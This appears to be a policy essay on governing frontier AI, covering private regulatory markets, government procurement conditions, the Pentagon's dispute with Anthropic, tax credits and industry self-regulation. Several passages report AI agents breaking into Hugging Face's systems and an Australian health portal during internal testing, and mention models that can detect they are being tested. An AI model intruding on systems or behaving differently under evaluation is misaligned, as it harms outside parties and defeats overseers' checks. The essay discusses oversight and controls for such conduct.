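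Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, could lead to something stronger. It speeds up both laws, with the rules for becoming an IVO due by 1 May 2027. The registry of auditors is also due in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. The order gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to send the governor recommendations, developed with national experts, on four ideas:

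- placing IVO staff inside frontier developers
- having IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government has verified
- wider reporting of incidents, to include loss of control over a model

Staff inside a developer could see its unreleased systems, which an audit before launch might miss. Verification of safety frameworks would come closest to a regulatory market if the state required it, though developers would still write the frameworks. The recommendations aren't binding by themselves.

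Connecticut is starting smaller, with a pilot of up to five IVOs. The FRONTIER Act, which would create a federal scheme, is still a bill and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Can a legislature state the outcome?

The government can check whether the drone regulators meet their target. If a regulator's clients make a million flights a year, the limit of one successful attack per 10,000 flights allows 100 attacks. A regulator whose clients suffer 200 is clearly failing, and the government would know within a year.

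Suppose a legislature requires that no frontier model have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. A regulator that oversees ten models would collect only 100 model-years of experience in a decade. Even if each model were ten times as dangerous as the law allowed, there would be about a 37% chance of no catastrophe in that decade. To be 95% confident from the record alone that the models met the limit, the government would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe, which would take this regulator 300 years.

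Hadfield and Clark therefore use a principle in their example of a catastrophic risk, the use of frontier models to make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which tries to make models produce dangerous results. To get a licence, a company would have to show that its work justifies "high confidence" that terrorists couldn't use a model to help make certain toxins. A group of experts would decide what "high confidence" means, evaluate the companies often at first, and develop more specific measures as it learned.

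This seems workable, but it gives up part of what made the drone market attractive. The experts would be judging whether a regulator's testing methods are good enough, and regulators might start competing to please them. Regulators could struggle to get a new kind of test approved if the experts didn't already believe in it.

A government can set numerical targets for test results even if it can't set them for catastrophes. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Any regulator can measure those rates, but nobody knows how much a 95% refusal rate reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and a determined attacker needs only one harmful answer.

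The government could also test the regulators. Hadfield and Clark suggest that officials try to break into drone systems that a regulator oversees. For frontier models, officials could plant 40 hidden faults in test models and count how many each regulator finds. If one found 36 and another 20, the government would have a good reason to question the second one's licence before any disaster. The counts would also give an estimate of the detection rate, which Bova and colleagues consider a crucial measure of a regulatory market's health. However, officials can only plant faults they know about.

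Supporters can fairly say that other approaches have the same problem. The EU's AI Act and the US government's voluntary framework tell developers to assess and reduce their risks, but Hadfield and Clark point out that neither specifies how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it. A regulatory market would at least pay people to look for better ways to measure risk.

### Are there enough developers for a market?

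Hadfield and Clark warn that competition between regulators may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. A regulator needs several clients and has to fear losing some of them to a better rival. Vigilant payments also did less good when Bova reduced the number of AI companies from 50 to about ten, although cutting the number of regulators to ten made no difference.

Suppose there are six frontier developers and three regulators with two clients each. A regulator that loses one client loses half of its income, so it has a strong incentive not to upset either of them. Capping each regulator at a third of the market would make switching harder, because all three would be full and a developer could move only if another moved the opposite way at the same time.

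The government would also find it hard to take away a licence. If one of the three regulators lost its licence, two developers would need a new regulator, and the other two regulators would have no room for them under the cap. The government would have to lift the cap, halt a third of the industry or let the failing regulator carry on. Clark and Hadfield draw a similar lesson from the credit rating agencies, whose mistakes contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. So many financial rules relied on the agencies' ratings that the threat to withdraw their approved status wasn't credible.

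Licensing several regulators doesn't guarantee that they compete. England and Wales created something close to a regulatory market for legal services in 2007, and nine approved regulators now oversee lawyers there. But each mostly regulates its own profession, so a solicitor who wanted a different regulator might have to retrain for another one. Clark and Hadfield blame the difficulty of switching for the lack of new regulatory methods.

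Medical devices are a more encouraging case. Since 2017, a manufacturer has been able to hire one private auditor whose report satisfies regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. By August 2018, the scheme had 2,711 manufacturers and 14 auditors, or nearly 200 manufacturers per auditor. The auditors check compliance with existing standards, not outcomes, so the scheme is only a partial precedent, but it shows that private oversight can work across borders without governments agreeing on every rule.

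Hadfield and Clark respond to the shortage of clients mainly by proposing a global market. They imagine seven regulators of facial recognition, some of which check the training data while others test the results. Canada might license all seven, Japan the first six and the United Arab Emirates the last four. A company that hired the fourth regulator could sell in all three countries, and each country would still set its own targets. A larger market can support more regulators, but it doesn't create more frontier developers, most of which already sell around the world.

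A regulator that tests frontier models for weapons risks, for example, could also apply for a licence to test banking or hiring systems, so losing one frontier developer would no longer threaten its survival. This is probably the better reply, provided the skills carry over.

Governments also need enough staff to supervise the regulators. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, America's aviation regulator had delegated much of its safety certification to the manufacturers' own employees. One government inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people doing this work and reviewed the work of nine in the 2014 fiscal year. Hadfield and Clark answer that their private regulators would be independent of the manufacturers, and that watching five or ten regulators is easier than watching 1,000 AI companies. They concede that the government would still need a reliable budget and its own technical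 experts.

With 1,000 companies and ten regulators, each regulator would have about 100 clients and could afford to lose a demanding one. Its clients' accidents would also produce a useful record fairly quickly. Those numbers might fit drones, hiring software or banking, where many businesses deploy AI and failures are frequent enough to count. The market for frontier models, Hadfield and Clark's most detailed recent example, is much further from those numbers.

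## The case for using public money and market access

A regulatory market needs a law that makes every developer take part. Governments can act without such a law because they are also large customers and funders. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), law professor Arbel argues that rewards suit the United States while its policymakers see AI as a race with China and resist anything that might slow it. A tax credit or contract costs nothing to a developer that ignores it. Arbel also thinks nobody yet knows enough about AI safety to write good rules, so paying for research now would help legislators decide later what to require.

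A government can attach safety conditions to its purchases, pay for safety work, or let developers sell in its country only if their models pass certain tests. In the earlier example, the developer is $60 million short of buying a $100 million safety measure.

| Lever | What the government offers | What would close the $60 million gap |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing conditions | A contract | A contract that earns the developer $60 million in profit |
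| Payments | A tax credit, a prize or a promise to buy | A 60% tax credit, or a $60 million prize |
| Market access | Permission to sell in the country | A market that earns the developer $60 million in profit |

### What US agencies must test

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued two memos on AI in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI, and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. Both exempt national security systems.

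The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it under conditions close to real use and assess its likely effects. Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who run it, ensure that people can intervene and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. An agency that can't see a vendor's code or data can test the model by sending it queries and checking the answers.

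M-25-22 tells agencies to write contracts that let them monitor a product's performance and risks over time and switch vendors easily. Vendors may not train their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without its consent.

These rules protect the agency and the people it serves. A veterans' hospital that uses a model to decide which patients to see first has to check that it works on patients like its own. Neither memorandum requires anyone to check whether the same model could help someone design a weapon.

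A third memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It tells agencies to require "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" from the language models they buy, as President Trump had ordered that July. A government can use its purchasing power for aims that have little to do with safety.

The EU relies less on purchasing. Under its AI Act, companies that sell high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep records and test for accuracy, whether the buyer is a ministry or a private firm. Public buyers can also use voluntary model contract clauses, which procurement specialists drafted with the European Commission's support.

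### Audits as a condition of sale

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want governments to require independent audits of the frontier developers they buy from, with the strongest requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want government contracts to require these developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

This would go well beyond the federal memoranda, because the auditors would examine the whole company, not just the product on sale. Brundage and colleagues stress that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. They also warn that changes to a model can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, so a two-year contract would need repeated checks.

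Procurement is one of eight steps they recommend, alongside an accreditation programme for auditors and a body to supervise them. It is very unlikely to be enough on its own, because a developer that doesn't want government business can ignore the condition.

### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used Claude in classified systems before its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic allowed uses such as weapons development, intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), but ruled out lethal autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In January 2026 the department asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused.

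The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, WFMD reported. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should decide whether to allow these uses than about the uses themselves. In April the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported.

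The department also had a practical worry. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that a refusal during a military operation could cost lives. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

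The government could simply have bought from another supplier. Instead, on 27 February and 3 March, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record behind these actions "slim". Anthropic sued in two courts because the defence department had relied on two laws.

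| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful, and retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | The court permanently blocked the wider ban | The department can keep Claude out of its contracts |

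The appeals court decided that the second law doesn't require bad intent. The majority held that deliberately training Claude to refuse certain tasks, as Anthropic does, counts as manipulating how the product works. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the California judge left the department free to stop buying Claude.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to take the case. The same day, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely”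 A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His complaint that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development contradicts RedState's account of what the company had allowed.

In this case, a government buyer pushed for fewer restrictions, and other developers have presumably noticed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the ruling could apply to any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do, which gives bidders a reason to drop such restrictions in advance.

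The case is less informative about testing. A general who wants no limits on how he uses a model may still want it tested thoroughly, since he would rely on it in combat. Governments also have many buyers, and a health department might well ask for more restrictions than Anthropic offers. But each buyer would be asking for the kind of safety that affects its own work.

### How much is a government contract worth?

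In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was for two years, or about $100 million a year at most. That would have been about 0.15% of the company's revenue, which is about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that all of Anthropic's government contracts together bring in less than 1% of its revenue.

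That could still be enough to pay for a particular safeguard. If the developer in the example made a 30% profit on a $200 million contract, it would earn the missing $60 million and so would buy the safeguard to win the contract.

The contract is worth far too little to pay for a delay. If a new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10%, each month that extra testing delayed its release would cost the company about $565 million in revenue, almost three times the value of the whole contract.

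A government can threaten much more of a company's revenue than its own spending if it also scares off other customers. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns that customers may delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Yet Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in the third quarter, and it kept its two restrictions. If such an aggressive campaign couldn't make a leading developer loosen its rules, an ordinary contract clause probably couldn't make one adopt stricter rules that are very expensive to follow.

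The department got what it wanted by changing suppliers, since Anthropic's restrictions don't limit how the military uses other companies' models. Fortune (2026) reported that the department said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

### Two precedents: airbags and a vaccine

Small orders have sometimes helped a safety technology get started. American carmakers resisted airbag rules in the 1970s and early 1980s. In the mid-1980s the General Services Administration, which buys vehicles for federal agencies, ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with a driver's airbag. That was around 0.05% of the roughly 11 million new cars Americans bought in 1985. The order gave Ford a reason to start producing airbags and the government a fleet in which to observe them. Ford soon offered the airbag to the public as an option.

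Regulation also contributed to the spread of airbags after the order. In 1984 the government had told carmakers to start fitting automatic restraints, either airbags or self-fastening belts, from the 1987 model year. In 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. The purchase probably made the later rules easier to pass and to meet, because a large manufacturer had already shown that it could build cars with airbags.

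The vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children, is a better example of paying for something that doesn't have a market yet. Drug companies had little reason to build factories to supply countries that couldn't pay much. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion through an advance market commitment, a binding promise to help buy a product if someone makes it to an agreed standard.

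A company that joined had to supply doses for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a further $3.50 a dose on about the first fifth of its supply. Each company's share of the fund depended on how much of the target of 200 million doses a year it promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target, could therefore collect 15% of the fund, or $225 million. If no company had delivered a suitable vaccine, the donors would have kept their money.

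The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. However, the first two suppliers, GSK and Pfizer, had nearly finished developing their vaccines when the scheme began. The scheme's success is therefore stronger evidence that such a promise can expand production than that it can lead to an invention.

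For AI, the hard part would be writing the standard. A government could promise to buy licences for a monitoring tool that passed the hidden-fault test suggested for private regulators. Developers and start-ups would compete to build one, and taxpayers would pay nothing if they all failed. But a tool that passed might still miss kinds of fault that weren't in the test, whereas a vaccine that protects children in a trial will usually protect other children too.

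### Catalytic regulation

Arbel uses the term "catalytic regulation" for a set of rewards meant to make developers compete on safety. His model is Volvo, which introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959 and let its rivals copy it. In 1956, Ford had offered seat belts for $9 and gained no advantage from them. Arbel takes Volvo's later success as a sign that safety can sell, though Ford's experience suggests that it doesn't always.

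He proposes four kinds of reward:

- tax credits for developers' safety research
- tax credits for customers who buy certified AI
- advantages in government purchasing, such as priority for contracts and faster security clearances
- public honours, including a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year

The research credit is modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised work on rare diseases and was followed by hundreds of new drugs. Arbel points out that drug companies already had money, and the subsidy changed what they spent it on. He thinks AI developers need a similar push, since OpenAI publicly promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and then gave the team 1% or 2%.

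The orphan drug credit began at 50% of the cost of clinical tests and is now 25%. A 50% credit would reduce the developer's cost for the $100 million measure to $50 million, still $10 million more than it expects to save. With a 25% credit, the gap would be $35 million. A company with no taxable profit also has to wait to use an ordinary credit, and both OpenAI and Anthropic made operating losses in the third quarter.

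A prize could achieve more per dollar if the winner had to publish its method. In the earlier example, where four rivals can copy the measure, a $60 million prize would be enough to bring society $1 billion in benefits. But the government would waste its money if the developer was going to do the work anyway.

Arbel suggests the customer credit might be 10%. It would apply to foreign models too, so it could influence developers that American law can't easily reach. The credit might be expensive, although he describes his measures as low-cost. If all of Anthropic's sales qualified, a 10% credit would cost the government about $6.8 billion a year for that company alone.

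Critics say companies could relabel ordinary research as safety work, because progress in capabilities often improves safety scores too. Arbel replies that developers already spend so much on capabilities that an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no sense. That is probably true, but a company would need little more than some paperwork to claim a credit for work it had already planned. Arbel also proposes audits to deal with relabeling.

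His evidence for honours is mixed. One analysis put the benefits of the Baldrige Award, an American prize for well-run organisations, at about 820 times its costs. Workplaces in a federal safety recognition programme have injury rates about half their industries' averages, but safe workplaces are the most likely to apply, so much of that difference may have existed before they joined.

### Pooling access to national markets

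Refusing to let a developer sell in a country puts much more of its revenue at stake than refusing to buy from it. But a small country acting alone may still have too little leverage. If the developer in the example makes only $20 million in profit there, it would rather leave than buy the safety measure. Three such countries making the same demand together would put $60 million at stake, which is just enough, and ten would put up $200 million. The developer would also have to buy the measure only once to satisfy them all.

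According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want "middle powers" such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on pre-release tests and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and incident reports. LaForge and Orr hope for a common agenda by the Geneva AI summit in June 2027, and they think it could encourage the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards.

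Each member would be tempted to leave, because if a developer withheld its newest model from the group, a country that dropped the condition would get the model while businesses in the other member countries waited. The EU can hold its members to a common rule through its courts, but India and Brazil share no court that could enforce one. The United States might also retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies.

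The American government can also control access to AI models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled them for all its customers. The department later lifted the restrictions. The episode shows that a developer will act quickly when a government controls its access to customers. It also shows that the middle powers are in a weak position, because they can refuse an American model but can't make the American government let them have one.

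### Internal models and changes of government

A developer can meet a buyer's conditions without changing what it does elsewhere. Anthropic supplied the Defense Department with a separate version of its model, called ClaudeGov. Another developer could add safeguards to its government version but not to the one it sells to everyone else.

Conditions on a product also don't reach models that the developer is still testing or uses in-house. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which an ordinary contract for a finished model wouldn't have covered. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that misaligned behaviour in such work could undermine its safety research or introduce flaws into later models.

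The company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would deal with much of this if a government made them a condition of its contracts and the developer wanted the contracts enough to accept. But American courts may object when the government uses contracts to control conduct that has little to do with the purchase. They blocked much of President Biden's 2021 order that federal contractors require their staff to get COVID-19 vaccinations.

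Purchasing rules can also change quickly. Biden's memorandum on buying AI, M-24-18, applied to new solicitations from late March 2025, and the Trump administration replaced it less than two weeks later. The new memoranda kept the idea of testing the riskiest systems before use, which limited the change. Still, a developer deciding whether to spend several years on a safety technology can't rely on a memorandum for customers.

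The vaccine donors avoided this problem by signing legally binding commitments. Congress could similarly fund a long-term purchase or write testing conditions into a statute. But supporters would then need to win votes in Congress, which many of them hoped to avoid by using the government's purchasing power.

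## Industry self-regulation or public rules

Developers can also write their own safety rules without a government contract or a vote in Congress. By autumn 2026, the leading American developers were planning a joint standards body, and six companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Some critics think only public rules will restrain the developers. Others worry that shared rules of any kind will protect the developers from cheaper rivals.

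### The developers' case

The main argument for self-regulation is that developers know far more about their models than governments do. *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* (City Journal) claims that nobody in government can or should try to work out what sensible rules would be. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) argues more modestly that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. For example, an official might accept a good test score without realising that the model could detect it was being tested.

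Developers can also change their standards quickly. OpenAI redesigned its monitoring in the months after the Hugging Face breach, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

The law professor Aram Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, says that companies regulate themselves partly to keep governments away, and that the threat of outside regulation fades when they do it well. That gives them a reason to do it well, but it may also tempt them to do just enough to reassure legislators.

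### What the American plans require

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most capable models before the public could use them. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected most of the money to come from industry, because the organisation would need excellent engineers and a lot of computing. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects that this would give companies too much influence over how the body is run.

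Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then developed the idea into a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they went ahead without it. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of December there was no confirmed report of a launch, and the companies had not set out how the body would enforce its standards.

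President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the four promises each company made:

- internal controls to monitor models during training and use, and to stop them from hacking other systems
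- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord includes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still act against a company that broke its promises for misleading consumers, as it did against Zoom. But it would be hard to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust".

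The accord starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, similarly argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). His approach is simple because nobody has to agree on a common standard, and companies that act separately can't form a cartel. However, the natural incentives are weak when a model harms outsiders. If each company were fully responsible for its own products, it would have to pay for all the harm they caused, as Weil wants, but the accord requires nothing like that.

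### Laws that already apply

In the interview *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (WBOI, 2026), Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argued that product liability and tort law already apply to AI companies. She said consumer protection law can also cover companies that injure people by failing to take precautions, and she mentioned laws against hacking. She called the White House Accord "laughably toothless" and wants state and federal enforcers to hold executives personally accountable for the Hugging Face breach.

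*Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout, who complains that many people treat OpenAI's claim that it didn't intend the break-ins as settling the matter. That claim doesn't settle a negligence suit, but the hacking laws may be harder to use than she suggests. The main federal one mostly punishes people who enter a computer without permission on purpose, so prosecutors would have to show more than poor monitoring.

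Khan also argues that companies use self-regulation to head off government scrutiny. Meta began its own governance initiatives around 2018, and almost a decade later, she writes, jury trials revealed that it had concealed evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. This is good evidence that Meta's initiatives didn't expose the harm, but weaker evidence that they held back legislation. Congress has had many other reasons not to act, including the amount of money in politics, which Khan herself blames.

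Khan's position depends on someone enforcing the existing laws, a difficulty she largely acknowledges. She doubts that the FTC will seriously investigate executives who have private lunches with the president, even though the agency has confirmed that it is looking into companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs don't need the White House's approval, but they can usually act only after something has gone wrong. She therefore wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies.

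Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, is more willing to let developers help write the rules. In June 2026, AI executives offered the G7 governments a shared framework for setting standards. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), Wheeler argues that the G7 should accept, provided that governments and civil society join the process and the results are enforceable. Developers would then contribute their expertise without having the final say. The White House Accord did not meet his conditions. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

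### What a mandate adds

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the powers that the American plans lack. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

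For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, roughly OpenAI's recent annual rate, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. In the earlier example, the developer's financial incentive to buy its safety measure is $60 million too small. If the law required the measure, a 4% chance of the maximum fine would make up the difference, because the expected fine would be $60 million.

A mandate also covers companies that don't volunteer. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which independent experts wrote with input from industry and others. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way, an obligation it would not have under a purely voluntary scheme.

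But the Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the EU market, so a breach during an internal test, like OpenAI's in July, may fall outside it. The Commission's powers are also too new for anyone to tell how hard it will press a large American company.

Australia wants binding rules partly because of how OpenAI disclosed a breach, which the government called inadequate. An OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health statistics in June 2026, and the prime minister made this public on 23 September, according to Fladgate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plans the government announced on 10 November. Frontier developers would have to report incidents rapidly and allow independent evaluations, and there would be a new regulator and "significant penalties". The government has not yet published a bill, a starting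 date or a definition of which companies would be covered. Self-interest won't produce this kind of reporting, because a company gains little by announcing an intrusion that its victim hasn't noticed.

Public rules often arrive late. In one example from the Los Angeles Times, hydraulic gold mining had already devastated the Sacramento Valley when a court effectively banned it in 1884. Doctors identified black lung in coal miners in the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969. Voluntary standards could do some good while legislators debate. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) allows self-regulatory bodies a narrow role of this kind but thinks they can't replace public oversight.

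### Rules that keep rivals out

A safety rule usually costs a small company proportionately more than a large one. If each developer had to spend $20 million a year on audits, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 20% for one with sales of $100 million. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that burdens like this will stifle new companies, and suggests that the rules' real target may be the cheaper open-weight models that compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has also accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them, The Straits Times reported.

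A size threshold can exempt the smallest companies, but it does less for open-weight developers, some of which train very large models. They can't monitor everyone who downloads a model or recall it, so a rule that required either would ban the open release of any model it covered, however carefully the developer had tested it.

The Hugging Face breach shows one drawback of such a ban. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic's guardrails prevented Hugging Face from using Claude to analyse the attack, so it turned to GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. Attackers can also use models without guardrails, and the episode doesn't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from them.

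The magazine also suspects that developers want a joint slowdown because they could spend less without fearing that a rival would overtake them. This is probably partly true, but Anthropic has already committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing and would owe much of it even if it trained fewer models. In any case, a rule can benefit a company and still protect the public. Legislators should ask whether the rule burdens rivals more than the danger from their models justifies.

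### When cooperation becomes a cartel

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat an agreement to limit output much like an agreement to fix prices, because buyers pay more when a product is scarce. Courts are also reluctant to accept safety as a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. If three developers agreed not to release any new models for six months, they might break the law even if their aim was safety.

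Courts are usually more tolerant of safety standards, and weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. Suppose the three developers agree instead that an agent must stay within its permissions in 99.9% of test runs. A developer that achieves this in two months can release its model four months before a rival that needs six, a lead it would not have under the six-month freeze. The developers still compete, and they now have a reason to compete on safety.

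In practice, a standard has the same effect as a freeze if no current model can pass its test. Companies can also use a standard against a particular rival. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, packed a standards association's annual meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that they could be liable under antitrust law. An open-weight developer might bring a similar case if the Standards Authority's founders wrote tests that only closed models could pass.

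In a September essay quoted by The American Conservative, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for "certain kinds of safety conversations". Khan describes the request more broadly, as an exemption that would let companies coordinate on slowing development. Developers would still have to compete over release dates if the waiver covered only test results, incidents and standards, but a waiver that covered the pace of development would let them limit output. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, the current FTC chair, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging".

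Congress could avoid most of the problem by ordering a slowdown, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with one another. Amodei wrote that the "most effective method of pacing" is to regulate every American frontier developer, including those unwilling to cooperate.

### FINRA and the nuclear industry's institute

The Standards Authority's founders are copying FINRA without its government supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Another possible model is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

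| | FINRA | INPO | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Brokerage firms, most of which must join by law | All American nuclear plant operators, by choice | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders |
| Government body behind it | The SEC, which supervises it | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates the same plants | None |
| Strongest penalty | Expulsion, which stops a firm from dealing with the public | Pressure from other operators and on the company's board | Undecided |

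FINRA's power comes from the law. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties, and an expelled firm loses most of its business. A developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling its models.

Government supervision can also protect self-regulators from antitrust law. Members of the New York Stock Exchange used to fix their commissions, and in 1975 the Supreme Court exempted the practice from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to supervise those rates. The Standards Authority would struggle to claim a similar exemption without government supervision.

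The SEC has also had to correct the industry's regulator. In the 1990s, FINRA's predecessor failed to act against dealers who kept the gap between buying and selling prices artificially wide on the Nasdaq market. The SEC censured it in 1996 and made it improve its supervision. But having a supervisor doesn't guarantee success, since both the SEC and FINRA missed Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud.

INPO is a more encouraging precedent for developers, because it had no legal power over companies and had to persuade them. Experts from different companies inspect one another's plants. The Los Angeles Times article on nuclear power credits this system with making the industry safer and improving its economic performance, though its author sits on INPO's advisory board. He thinks the institute works because it focuses on learning about risks and leaves punishment to the government.

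INPO sometimes needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to punish an owner before the owner would make enough changes. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put pressure on the owner's board, and senior executives soon left.

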